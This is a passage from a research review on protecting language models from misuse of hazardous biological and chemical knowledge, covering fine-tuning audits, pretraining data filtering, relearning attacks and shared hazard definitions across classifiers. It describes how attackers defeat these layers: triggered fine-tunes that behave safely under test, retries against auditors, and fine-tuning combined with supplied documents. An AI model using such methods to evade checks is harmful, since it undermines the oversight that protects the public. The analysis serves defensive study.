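All these defences are designed to preserve refusals, and their results do not show whether unlearned knowledge stays hidden. A fine-tuned copy might regain that knowledge and still pass a test of refusals, then reveal the knowledge in response to a softly worded request like Karne's.

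### Testing the tuned copy

Testing the fine-tuned model can catch damage that was invisible in the training data, but an attacker can train the model to answer safely during the test. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 that gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% when a condition known only to the attacker was met.

Egler and colleagues therefore built an auditor, an AI agent that can read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and design tests based on what it finds. It gives each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The table shows the share of audits that detected an attack when at most 1% of audits of harmless jobs raised an alarm.

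| What the auditor could use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The training data, questions to both models and the standard requests | 35.6% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The result for all tools is fragile. The test included only 100 audits of harmless models, 20 for each of five models, so a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm. Removing only the tool for running code lowered detection to 4.2% at this rate, but made almost no difference at a 5% rate, where both versions caught about 60% of attacks. Having a second agent review ten audits of the same job was more promising. With only the training data and the ability to question the models, this method caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

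Some of the false alarms were also partly right, because the job had weakened the model's refusals. The researchers labelled jobs by intent, so a high score for a job with harmless intent counted as an error even if the refusals were weaker. A provider needs to know the intent to decide whether to ban a customer, but it only needs to know whether the refusals are weaker to decide whether to release the fine-tuned copy.

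### Limits on who may fine-tune

Even a fairly good audit of fine-tuning jobs needs account rules that limit repeated attempts. If an auditor catches 56.2% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who submits three jobs will get at least one through 82% of the time. A provider could prevent retries by suspending an account after the first clear detection, provided the attacker cannot easily open another.

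Automatic suspension penalizes legitimate customers when an alarm is false. If one job in a thousand is malicious, a 1% false positive rate produces about 18 false alarms for every attack caught. A provider with few, well-identified customers can review these cases by hand. Invitation-only access, like Microsoft's for GPT-5, makes this review easier, but neither company has published evidence that its access rules reduce misuse. Closing a service to new customers doesn't prevent misuse by existing customers or by anyone who takes over their accounts.

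Strict checks can also obstruct legitimate work. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a question on Microsoft's support site, described an organisation that had permission to change its run-time filters. Microsoft's separate data check still rejected the organisation's training file because it contained violent examples, which the organisation needed to build a classifier. Keeping the two permissions separate is sensible, since a customer who could both retrain the model and relax its filters would control most of the remaining layers of protection.

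### What providers leave unpublished

OpenAI names its 13 test categories but not the pass marks. One category covers instructions for illegal acts, but none is specifically for biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking. Microsoft's four categories do not cover these subjects separately either. A fine-tuned copy could therefore pass even if it had regained knowledge that unlearning had removed, unless the companies also run tests that they have not described. It is unclear from the published material whether any model open to fine-tuning has undergone unlearning.

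Anecdotal reports from customers suggest that OpenAI's internal checks differ from its public moderation model and can change. *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, says OpenAI rejected a training file as unsafe although the public model had flagged nothing in it. *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* reports that a dataset which had once passed OpenAI's tests later failed them, and a reply says OpenAI had released an update to fix the problem.

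Neither company reports in its guidance how many jobs it rejects, how many attacks it has missed or how well its classifiers work on fine-tuned copies of its models. Microsoft says it keeps only the final verdict on whether a customer can deploy a model. The attacks in Egler's study got past OpenAI's checks in 2025, but the public record does not show whether they still would.

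## Models pretrained without the hazardous data

Developers can filter pretraining data to keep hazardous knowledge out of the weights, so that fine-tuning has nothing to bring back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this holds up under attack in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied the filter. Other open studies of filtering at the time used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Several leading developers had said they filtered their data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

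### A keyword list with a classifier behind it

The researchers wanted to remove the kind of biology that WMDP tests. Their main training collection held about 410 million web documents, so they needed a first check that took little compute. They used a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had drawn from research papers. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The rest went to a small classifier, which separated hazardous biology from ordinary science.

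The strong filter used only the keyword list and removed every document the list flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with extra scientific and instructional text. The weak filter also used only the list in the main stage, but added the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% of the documents there. Even running both steps on all the data added less than 1% to the computation for training.

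On labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, so the strong filter also discards a lot of harmless biology. Most of the hazardous test documents were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, so the list may miss more hazardous material in other kinds of writing.

### What the filtered models still knew

WMDP scores can overstate what a model knows. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, and three other models all picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions when shown only the options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also reported results without those 405 questions. In a harder version of the test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

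| Model | All biology questions | Without the guessable questions | Options rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the models rated each option separately, the strong filter brought the score down to chance. When they could compare the options, both filtered models still scored about nine points above chance, even with the guessable questions excluded. They may have kept some of the knowledge or been good at eliminating wrong answers.

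The filtered models might also have scored lower because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions in training. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 more questions from other subjects. Both improved by about two points, so the gap between them remained.

The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, which includes some biology, by 1.7 points. Averaged over four general tests, the strongly filtered model scored about half a point lower than the unfiltered one, and the weakly filtered model scored slightly higher.

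### Circuit breaking as a comparison

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which had ranked in an earlier benchmark as the most tamper-resistant of the methods that developers apply after pretraining. Circuit breaking adds small trainable parts to several layers of the model and trains them to leave activations on harmless text unchanged while moving activations on hazardous text to right angles with the original ones. The aim is to prevent later layers from extracting the hazardous text's meaning from those activations.

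In a variant, the researchers also trained the model to withhold the hazardous knowledge when they disturbed its activations to draw that knowledge out. Either version may leave the facts in the weights.

### Results by attack

Before any attack, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the model rated options separately. The difference between them was clearer under attack. The paper shows these results as graphs without exact scores, so the table only compares the two methods.

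| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Better than no safeguard | Better than filtering |
| Adversarial text in the prompt | Better on average | Worse on average |
| Changes to activations, multiple-choice questions | Surprisingly weak | Better, in the variant with disturbed activations |
| Changes to activations, options rated separately | Better | Worse |
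| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology | Resisted up to 10,000 steps | Gave way much sooner |
| Benign fine-tuning | No change | Quickly undone |
| Hazardous text supplied with the question | Failed | Held |
| Fine-tuning combined with supplied text | Failed | Failed |

The longest fine-tuning attack used about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted it more than ten times as well as the models protected only after pretraining. Among the earlier studies compared, the longest such attack ran for 3,000 steps.

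Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text gives better evidence that the knowledge was missing, because it adds almost none of the relevant biology. It did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, much as unrelated examples had undone RMU in Łucki's experiment.

Attacking the filtered models by changing their activations worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the models rated each option separately. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suspect that the attack improved the models' guessing rather than revealing hidden facts, though they did not test this directly.

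They also admit that 10,000 steps is not much. Someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more, and their own attacks each took about 17 hours on two processors. They think good training data would be harder to get. WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, although that sum covered more than the documents an attacker would need. Nobody has yet measured how the quality of an attacker's documents affects how much the model relearns.

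### Hazardous text in the prompt

A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still use them when they appear in its prompt. The researchers tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that another model wrote from summaries of biology papers. They asked each question with and without the summary that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Models with circuit breaking did not, because the method disrupts their processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from. Combining filtering with circuit breaking kept this protection and improved resistance to worked examples and to changes in the activations.

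O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little when someone can already search for the text, since they could read it themselves. This is convincing when a single summary states the answer, but less so if the model can explain a difficult paper to a novice, or combine twenty papers and correct the novice's plan. The experiment tested neither of these, and both depend on general skills that a filter does not remove.

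A developer who hosts the model can use this weakness to give trusted users more help. The model could lack the hazardous knowledge by default, and the developer could connect it to a database of sensitive biology only when a vetted researcher is using it.

For other users, a guard could read the supplied text before the model does. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) tested this with Llama Guard 3, giving it each user's request and the web page an AI agent would read. The guard still responded mostly to the request, so a harmless-looking request could pass even if the page gave the model what it needed for a harmful answer. Karne's indirect requests would exploit the same weakness. Such a guard is also hard to place when the agent does its own searching, because nobody knows which page it will read until it finds one.

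### How one attacker can defeat both layers

Filtering and circuit breaking seem to complement each other, because each withstands the attack that defeats the other. Filtering fails against supplied text, and circuit breaking fails against benign fine-tuning. A developer who used both methods and tried each attack separately could find that both attacks failed.

Fine-tuning the model and also supplying a document defeated every defence in the study, whether used alone or together. The fine-tuning stops the model from scrambling hazardous text, and the document provides the facts that the filter removed.

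The same attacker may be able to defeat both layers, even though the layers fail for different reasons and don't share a flaw like the guards' reliance on explicit wording. Suppose one attacker in ten can fine-tune the model and one in ten has the hazardous documents. If the two groups overlapped only by chance, one attacker in a hundred could defeat both layers. But someone with the skill and patience for one task is more likely to manage the other, and if the two groups were the same people, the figure would be one in ten. A developer can't measure this overlap by testing the model, because it depends on who the attackers are.

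An outside classifier could still stop the answer, but only if the developer hosts the model.

### Small models and multiple-choice tests

The unfiltered model in these experiments was weak. It correctly answered 52.8% of the WMDP biology questions, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size trained on far more data. A more capable model might rebuild some of the missing knowledge, as Barez and colleagues warned. None of the tests involved long reasoning, images or agents that use tools.

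The models also had no chat training, so the study does not show how filtering works alongside refusals. The training text was mostly English, so the study also does not address the gap in other languages described earlier.

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works better against some harms than others. They attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the other and was much more vulnerable to worked examples in the prompt. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise scientific facts because they come from a small set of documents, whereas a willingness to insult people or comply with harmful requests needs no rare facts and can be learned from almost any part of the training data.

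The researchers also trained filtered models on false biology, aiming to misinform them as well as keep them ignorant. This training did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it sometimes raised the models' scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology helped the models guess better on the tests.

### Whether slow relearning shows that knowledge is missing

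Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute the main result using O'Brien's own models. Many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, and some learn faster than others. The team changed the weights of both models without changing their outputs, then fine-tuned them for 293 steps. The table gives averages over three runs.

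| Model | Accuracy on questions used in training | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, weights changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, weights changed to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The filtered model could be made to learn almost as fast as the unfiltered one, which could itself be made to look just as resistant to tampering. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance against an attacker who can make the filtered model learn this fast.

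Their numbers do not fully support that conclusion. A model can score well on its training questions by memorising them, so the other questions are a better test of what it knows. The change to the filtered model reduced its disadvantage on those questions from 14.7 points to 6.0. The remaining gap could be real or due to chance, since single runs varied by about five points. The runs were also far shorter than O'Brien's, and they do not affect the findings on benign fine-tuning or prompt-only attacks.

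Rosati and colleagues' mathematical point is harder to answer. They constructed a model that carries no information about the answers, which roughly meets Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, but it still learns them in a single step. A model can therefore lack a fact and still learn it very quickly. Slow relearning does not prove that a fact was missing either, since the slowed model in the table had never lost its knowledge. Developers need separate tests for what the model has kept and for how quickly an attacker can teach it more.

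### Filtering words instead of documents

O'Brien's filter keeps or drops whole documents, so when a harmless article contains one hazardous sentence, the filter must either keep the sentence or drop the article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, labelled individual tokens instead. One version let the model read the unwanted tokens but did not train it to predict them. A stricter version also replaced them with a blank marker.

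One study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The stricter version of token filtering made the largest models as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model given about 1/7,000 of the training. With document filtering, the fraction was only about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, and the largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on their knowledge of more distant subjects.

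The filters differed less in how well they resisted fine-tuning. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took only about 1.5 times as many tokens of medical text as undoing RMU. Not training on the unwanted tokens raised this to 3 times, and blanking them out raised it to 13. Document filtering did much better in O'Brien's comparison with circuit breaking, so the size of its advantage seems to depend heavily on the subject, the filter and the method it is compared with.

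Filtering also changed how well refusal training worked. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. Models with the stricter token filter refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suggest that a model can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. If these results also hold for weapons knowledge, token filtering could make later refusal training more effective, while document filtering could leave a model less able to separate hazardous questions from harmless ones.

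The researchers added random errors to their labels and found that even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Setting the classifier to remove more text compensated for this, but also made the models somewhat worse at everything else.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Another approach is to train on the hazardous text but control where the model stores what it learns. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as on that subject could change only the reserved part. They trained on some of the harmless text with that part switched off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved part's parameters to zero.

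Mislabelled documents do less damage with this method than with filtering. Once the reserved part of the model has learned something about a subject, further text on that subject mostly changes that part, even without a label. In one experiment, researchers tried to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model but left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. The finished model had learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on just under 1 million tokens of it. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens as usual.

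They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then measured how much biology text it took to bring the knowledge back.

| Method | Biology text needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Removing biology articles from the data | 85 million tokens |
| Removing related subjects too | 92 million tokens |
| Reserved part set to zero | 92 million tokens |

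The method matched the stricter filter while keeping more knowledge of related chemistry and medicine, and it slowed training by about 5% to 6%. A single training run also produces two models, one with the sensitive knowledge for trusted users and one without it for everyone else.

The models were too small for WMDP to give useful results. Shilov and colleagues also expect their method to fail, as filtering does, when someone supplies the missing text in the prompt.

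Others are adapting the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into certain experts that the developer can then remove. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies related training to models of up to 32 billion parameters, compared with at most 5 billion in earlier work, but it targets unwanted behaviours rather than knowledge.

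### Relearning gets cheaper as models improve

A better model understands related subjects better, which could make the missing subject easier to learn. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured this by withholding single skills from models of up to 7 billion parameters. In one case, they never trained a chess model on replies to check, although those replies still appeared in the games it read.

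Their formula for how well a model does when a filter leaves a fraction f of the relevant training examples is

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

The odds are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. Odds(1) is the value for a model trained on all the examples, and odds(0) is the value for one trained on none. These two models and the filtered model must be equally good at everything else. Suppose the model trained on all the examples is right 90% of the time, so its odds are 9, and the model trained on none is right 10% of the time, so its odds are 1/9. If the filter leaves one example in ten, the filtered model's odds are 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9, or 1, and the model is right half the time. If the filter leaves one in fifty, the model is right about 22% of the time.

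The formula was accurate for replies to check in chess and for country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter model, but much less accurate for several other skills. Nobody has tested it on hazardous biology. If it holds even roughly for that subject, a filter that misses 2% of the relevant text could leave more knowledge than a developer would expect.

When Marosi and Antal gave their best chess models the missing examples, the models needed 0.1% to 0.8% as much data as a new model to reach the same level. Counting some preparatory training without those examples raises the share to between 3.1% and 7.5%. Learning an invented rule of the same difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as learning the true one, so the models had already learned part of the true rule from the rest of the games. A 7-billion-parameter model similarly regained the programming language Rust after a filter had removed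 97% of it from the training data.

Rathi and Radford found that the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one widens as models improve, but closing the gap also takes less data. In claims about durable removal, "from scratch" therefore has to mean only that the model starts without the missing facts, because a capable model already has a lot of related knowledge.

Data filtering has the same limit in protein models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made a 3-billion-parameter model clearly worse at predicting the results of laboratory tests on viral proteins. Fine-tuning the filtered model on the withheld proteins left no measurable difference between it and the unfiltered model.

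Some researchers are trying to make relearning itself harder. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that pushes the model away from the unwanted subject during pretraining. In a 113-million-parameter model, the combination gave a better balance between resistance to relearning and general ability than the extra training alone. The models had at most about 1 billion parameters, and the subject was again medicine. The advantage over token filtering disappeared sooner in the largest model than in a model half its size, so it may not last in much bigger models.

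O'Brien's longest attack used 300 million tokens, equal to about 0.05% of each model's pretraining data. Marosi and Antal report that in Rathi and Radford's experiments, fine-tuning restored the missing knowledge with less than 0.2% of the pretraining data, and that this share fell as models grew. If O'Brien's models behaved similarly, an attack a few times longer might have succeeded. Developers who rely on a filter should therefore measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the knowledge in each new model, and should include attacks that continue until it returns.

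## One definition of harm behind filters, refusals and classifiers

A pretraining filter removes only documents that match its hazard definition, the written rules or examples used to decide what content counts as dangerous. Refusal training and safety classifiers also need a hazard definition. Writing one takes experts who are hard to find, so a developer may well use the same definition for all three.

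Suppose the rules for biology cover dangerous viruses but leave out a certain kind of toxin. The filter keeps documents about the toxin, and the model learns from them. The refusal training contains no requests about it, so the model may answer one. The classifier was not trained on examples of it, so it may let the answer through. An attacker could ask directly, without using soft wording or a rare language or splitting up the question, because every layer would be working as specified.

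A model that refuses to help with viruses may also refuse to help with toxins that the definition omits, because the requests look similar. But where the layers do not generalise in this way, adding more of them barely helps. Suppose the definition leaves out 5% of hazardous requests. The model's refusals and the classifier both miss all of those, and each independently misses 5% of the rest. Each layer then misses about 9.8% of hazardous requests, and 5.2% get past both, compared with less than 1% if their failures were independent. The correlation ρ between their failures is about 0.5. A third layer of the same quality with the same definition would lower the 5.2% only to 5.0%, and further layers could not bring it below 5%.

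Testing will not reveal the problem if the developer also takes the test requests from the shared definition, because the test will then include none of the omitted requests. The developer will measure 0.25% of requests getting past the two layers, about a twentieth of the true figure, and a ρ of zero.

### WMDP as source, attack and test

O'Brien and colleagues are unusually open about where the hazard definition in their filtering study came from. WMDP comes with a "forget set" of 24,453 biology papers, including papers used to write its questions. O'Brien's team used this set or the questions at almost every stage of the study.

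| Part of the study | Source of its hazard definition |
|---|---|
| Keyword list | Terms that the language model Llama 3.3 70B drew from 15,231 papers in the forget set |
| Document classifier | The same papers, rewritten versions of them, and web documents that Llama labelled |
| Accuracy check on the filters | Other papers from the forget set, with rewritten versions and Llama's labels |
| Fine-tuning attack | The whole forget set |
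| Test with text supplied in the prompt | Questions written from 1,000 abstracts in the forget set |
| Main test of hazardous knowledge | WMDP's own questions |

Llama's labels added some variety, but they covered only web documents that the keyword list had already flagged. If the list had no terms for a hazardous subject, the labels could not reveal the gap.

This reuse affects the results in opposite ways. A filter built from the sources of the test questions is especially well suited to those questions, so it would probably do worse on hazards that someone else had chosen. The fine-tuning attack was also well suited to the questions, which makes the filter look weaker than it would be against an attacker with less suitable documents.

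O'Brien and colleagues took WMDP as their target and say they did not try to settle where the boundary of acceptable biology should lie. That was reasonable for their purpose, but most of WMDP's six biology categories concern viruses, and a low score does not show that a model lacks knowledge of hazards outside those categories.

### From written rules to training data

Anthropic builds its main classifiers from a document that it calls a constitution. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the process:

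1. The developer lists restricted and permitted kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is on the first list and explaining high-school chemistry is on the second.
2. A model without refusal training writes requests that span both lists, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and adds known jailbreak techniques. A language model also invents new attacks.
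4. The developer adds a pool of harmless requests and answers, then trains language models to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

The third step should help with some of the weaknesses described earlier, such as poor coverage of other languages. But translating a request does not change its subject, and the model that generates attacks takes its forbidden questions from the examples written in step two. If the constitution leaves out a hazardous subject, no later step is designed to add it. The harmless pool might even contain a few questions on that subject, which would train the classifier to allow them.

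Sharma and colleagues present reuse as an advantage of the method, since the labelled examples can train other safeguards, such as probes. Anyone who reads the constitution can also see what the classifiers are supposed to do.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first-generation classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They needed 23.7% more computation and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Their constitution was for chemical weapons, and the tests tried unfamiliar jailbreaks within that field. The 4.4% therefore measures resistance to new methods of attack, and the tests would not have revealed a hazard that the constitution's writers had overlooked.

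### Anthropic's pretraining filter

In August 2025, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in which Chen, Tucker and colleagues applied the same approach to pretraining data. They compared several ways to find documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and chose a small language model trained as a constitutional classifier. They refer readers to Sharma and colleagues for the method and an example constitution.

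At the selected threshold, filtering lowered the model's WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing scores 25%, so this removed a third of the model's margin over chance. General abilities did not drop significantly. The experiments did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

The filter and Anthropic's deployed classifiers therefore share a method, and six of the eleven people who wrote the filtering report also worked on the classifier paper. Chen and colleagues mention "our CBRN constitution" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but only in connection with another filter that they tried. They do not say that the chosen filter used the same rules or training examples as any deployed classifier, although shared rules are plausible. The chosen filter was probably a separate model, because it was much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Sharma's team trained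 for their improved classifiers. Chen and colleagues also do not say whether any released version of Claude was trained on the filtered data.

Chen and colleagues used WMDP both to compare their filters and to score the finished models. They had no labelled documents for comparing the filters, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer WMDP questions and ordinary science questions. They treated the WMDP answers as harmful documents and the science answers as harmless ones.

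This comparison was a poor guide to real data. The best filter on the artificial documents was a large model prompted with the constitution. When the researchers added it as a second check after the small classifier, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

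They also read samples of the documents their filter had flagged and found that these matched what they wanted to remove. This check can reveal false positives, but to find a subject the filter missed, a reviewer would have to read documents it had kept.

### Filters passed from one OpenAI model to another

OpenAI says in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it reused the CBRN filters it had made for GPT-4o on the training data of these two open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on the same models, adds that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology datasets.

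If GPT-4o's filters missed a subject, the gpt-oss models could have learned it too, unless OpenAI had since updated the filters. The mistake would matter more in the gpt-oss models because their weights are open and anyone can run them without a classifier.

This does not show that the filters share a definition with OpenAI's other safeguards. OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train the gpt-oss models to refuse, and says the models follow its safety policies by default. The model card does not specify whether those policies define hazardous biology the same way the filters do.

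The GPT-5 system card comes closer to documenting one tool in two layers. In it, OpenAI says it uses its Moderation API, a service for checking text, and safety classifiers to keep harmful material out of training data. The statement gives sexual content involving minors as an example and does not mention weapons.

| Case | Documented | Inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien's models | WMDP material defined the filter's target, the fine-tuning attack and the tests | Which hazards outside WMDP the filter missed |
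| Anthropic's filtering experiments | The filter used the constitutional method, and WMDP served both to compare filters and to score models | Whether the filter shared rules or examples with deployed classifiers |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters | Whether the filters and refusals share a definition of hazardous biology |
| GPT-5 | Moderation tools helped screen the training data | Whether they screened it for weapons knowledge |

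Stella Biderman, who worked on O'Brien's study, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. She blamed competition and worries about copyright. Outsiders therefore have little chance of checking the last column, although a company could answer most of it without publishing the rules.

### Different detectors trained on the same rules

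Safeguards that share a definition of harm can still complement each other on the subjects it covers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a quarter of the examples they had used for two external classifiers. Another constitutional classifier had labeled those examples, so all these detectors had learned nearly the same definition.

The team compared the probe with two external classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get weapons information out of a model. The probe's scores correlated less with the better classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the better classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the best weighting on the same exchanges they used to measure the result, which inflates the combination's measured performance,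 but equal weights did almost as well.

This is compatible with Karne's finding that probes were a poor second check on the model, because Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with other classifiers, not with the model. A probe may complement a guard that reads text, but it may still share many of the model's failures.

In the finished 2026 system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to an external classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. The system then averages the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. Anthropic estimates that this adds about 1% to computation. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the system and found one serious vulnerability. None found a single method that got the model to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

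In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic compares this with the earlier 0.38%, but Cunningham's version of the older design flagged only 0.073%, so most of the reduction came before the new design.

All of these attacks sought information about weapons that the constitution covers, so the low correlation is not evidence about subjects the constitution omits. An omission could also cause the probe to score a harmful exchange low, in which case the exchange would never reach the external classifier.

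### How one rewrite moved the boundary

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology. A reporter who asked "What is protein?" got an answer from a weaker model instead, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the overblocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped partway through a task.

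A boundary this wide gives some protection against omissions, because the classifier blocks all of biology, including dangerous subjects that nobody thought to list.

In August, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, with advice from internal and external experts, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, fell by about 85%. Most everyday questions about health and schoolwork should now reach Fable, but requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design are still diverted.

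The change greatly reduced the burden on harmless users, but its effect on protection is unclear. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use biology, but it gives no miss rate. It also says the classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, so greater accuracy may account for part of the 85%. To separate the two effects, Anthropic could run the old and new classifiers on hazardous requests written by people who had not worked on the constitution. If the new one misses more of them, the narrower boundary has weakened protection.

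The rewrite also makes the details of the constitution more important. An expert who failed to think of a hazard did little harm under the old rules, but the new rules let through any hazard that happens to fall within a description of harmless use.

Changing which requests are allowed can also change what counts as an error. Anthropic says in *Made with Fable 5.1* that its newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because users may now ask the model to find software flaws. The classifier should now allow some requests that it was supposed to block under the old rules. A developer comparing error rates from before and after such a change should therefore score both versions against the same rules.

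The August announcement covers only the classifier. Anthropic retrained the classifier within weeks, but changing what a model learned in pretraining would mean training the model again. Even if a company starts with one definition of harm for every layer, the pretraining filter may soon be using an older version than the classifier. This can help if the older definition was broader, but it can also leave knowledge of a newly recognised hazard in the model's weights after the classifier has been trained to block it.

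### Reasons to share a definition and reasons not to

Sharing one definition of harm keeps the layers consistent. If the filter removes a subject that the other safeguards allow, the model will answer permitted questions about it badly. A shared definition also saves expert time. Few people can say which steps in a biological process are dangerous, and asking them separately for each layer would be expensive and would spread sensitive information. It also makes auditing easier, because a reviewer who finds a gap in one set of rules can have it corrected everywhere.

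The last of these advantages depends on someone finding the gap. Separate definitions make it less likely that every layer has the same gap, but the reduction may be small. Suppose two teams each leave out 5% of hazardous subjects. If their omissions were independent, both would leave out the same 0.25%. With a ρ of 0.5, both would leave out the same 2.6%, about half of what each team misses. Knight and Leveson's programmers made many of the same mistakes without talking to each other, and experts who have read the same papers may also overlook the same hazards.

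Separate definitions also disagree about harmless content, so together they block more of it.

Adding a different kind of safeguard can correct some errors even if it uses the same definition of harm. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a classifier that flagged harmless discussions of current events, partly because its synthetic training data did not capture the grey areas of real conversation. A second tool analysed several flagged conversations together and correctly classified them as harmless. Because it analysed only flagged conversations, it could correct false alarms but could not catch harmful conversations the classifier had missed.

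The best compromise is probably to build all the safeguards from one set of rules and test them against a separate set. This preserves most of the consistency and saves most of the expert time. A second team's list of hazards would serve as a check on the first team's without adding a layer that blocks harmless requests.

### A test for shared omissions

The second team should list hazardous subjects from its own analysis of what an attacker would need, before it sees the developer's rules. For each subject, it writes requests in plain, explicit English, so that soft wording and translation cannot explain a failure. It also writes harmless requests on neighbouring subjects. The developer then checks every layer separately:

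- **Filter:** it runs known documents on the subject through the filter and counts how many it keeps.
- **Knowledge:** it tests a version of the model without refusal training to see whether it can answer.
- **Refusals:** it sends the requests to the normal model with the classifiers switched off.
- **Classifiers:** it runs them on the requests, and on harmful answers from the version without refusals, whether or not the normal model would refuse.

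The results should stay grouped by subject because an average would hide a complete failure on one subject in twenty. If the shared definition of harm omitted a subject, the results would show the filter keeping most documents on that subject and the other safeguards letting through most requests about it, even though all of them do well on other subjects.

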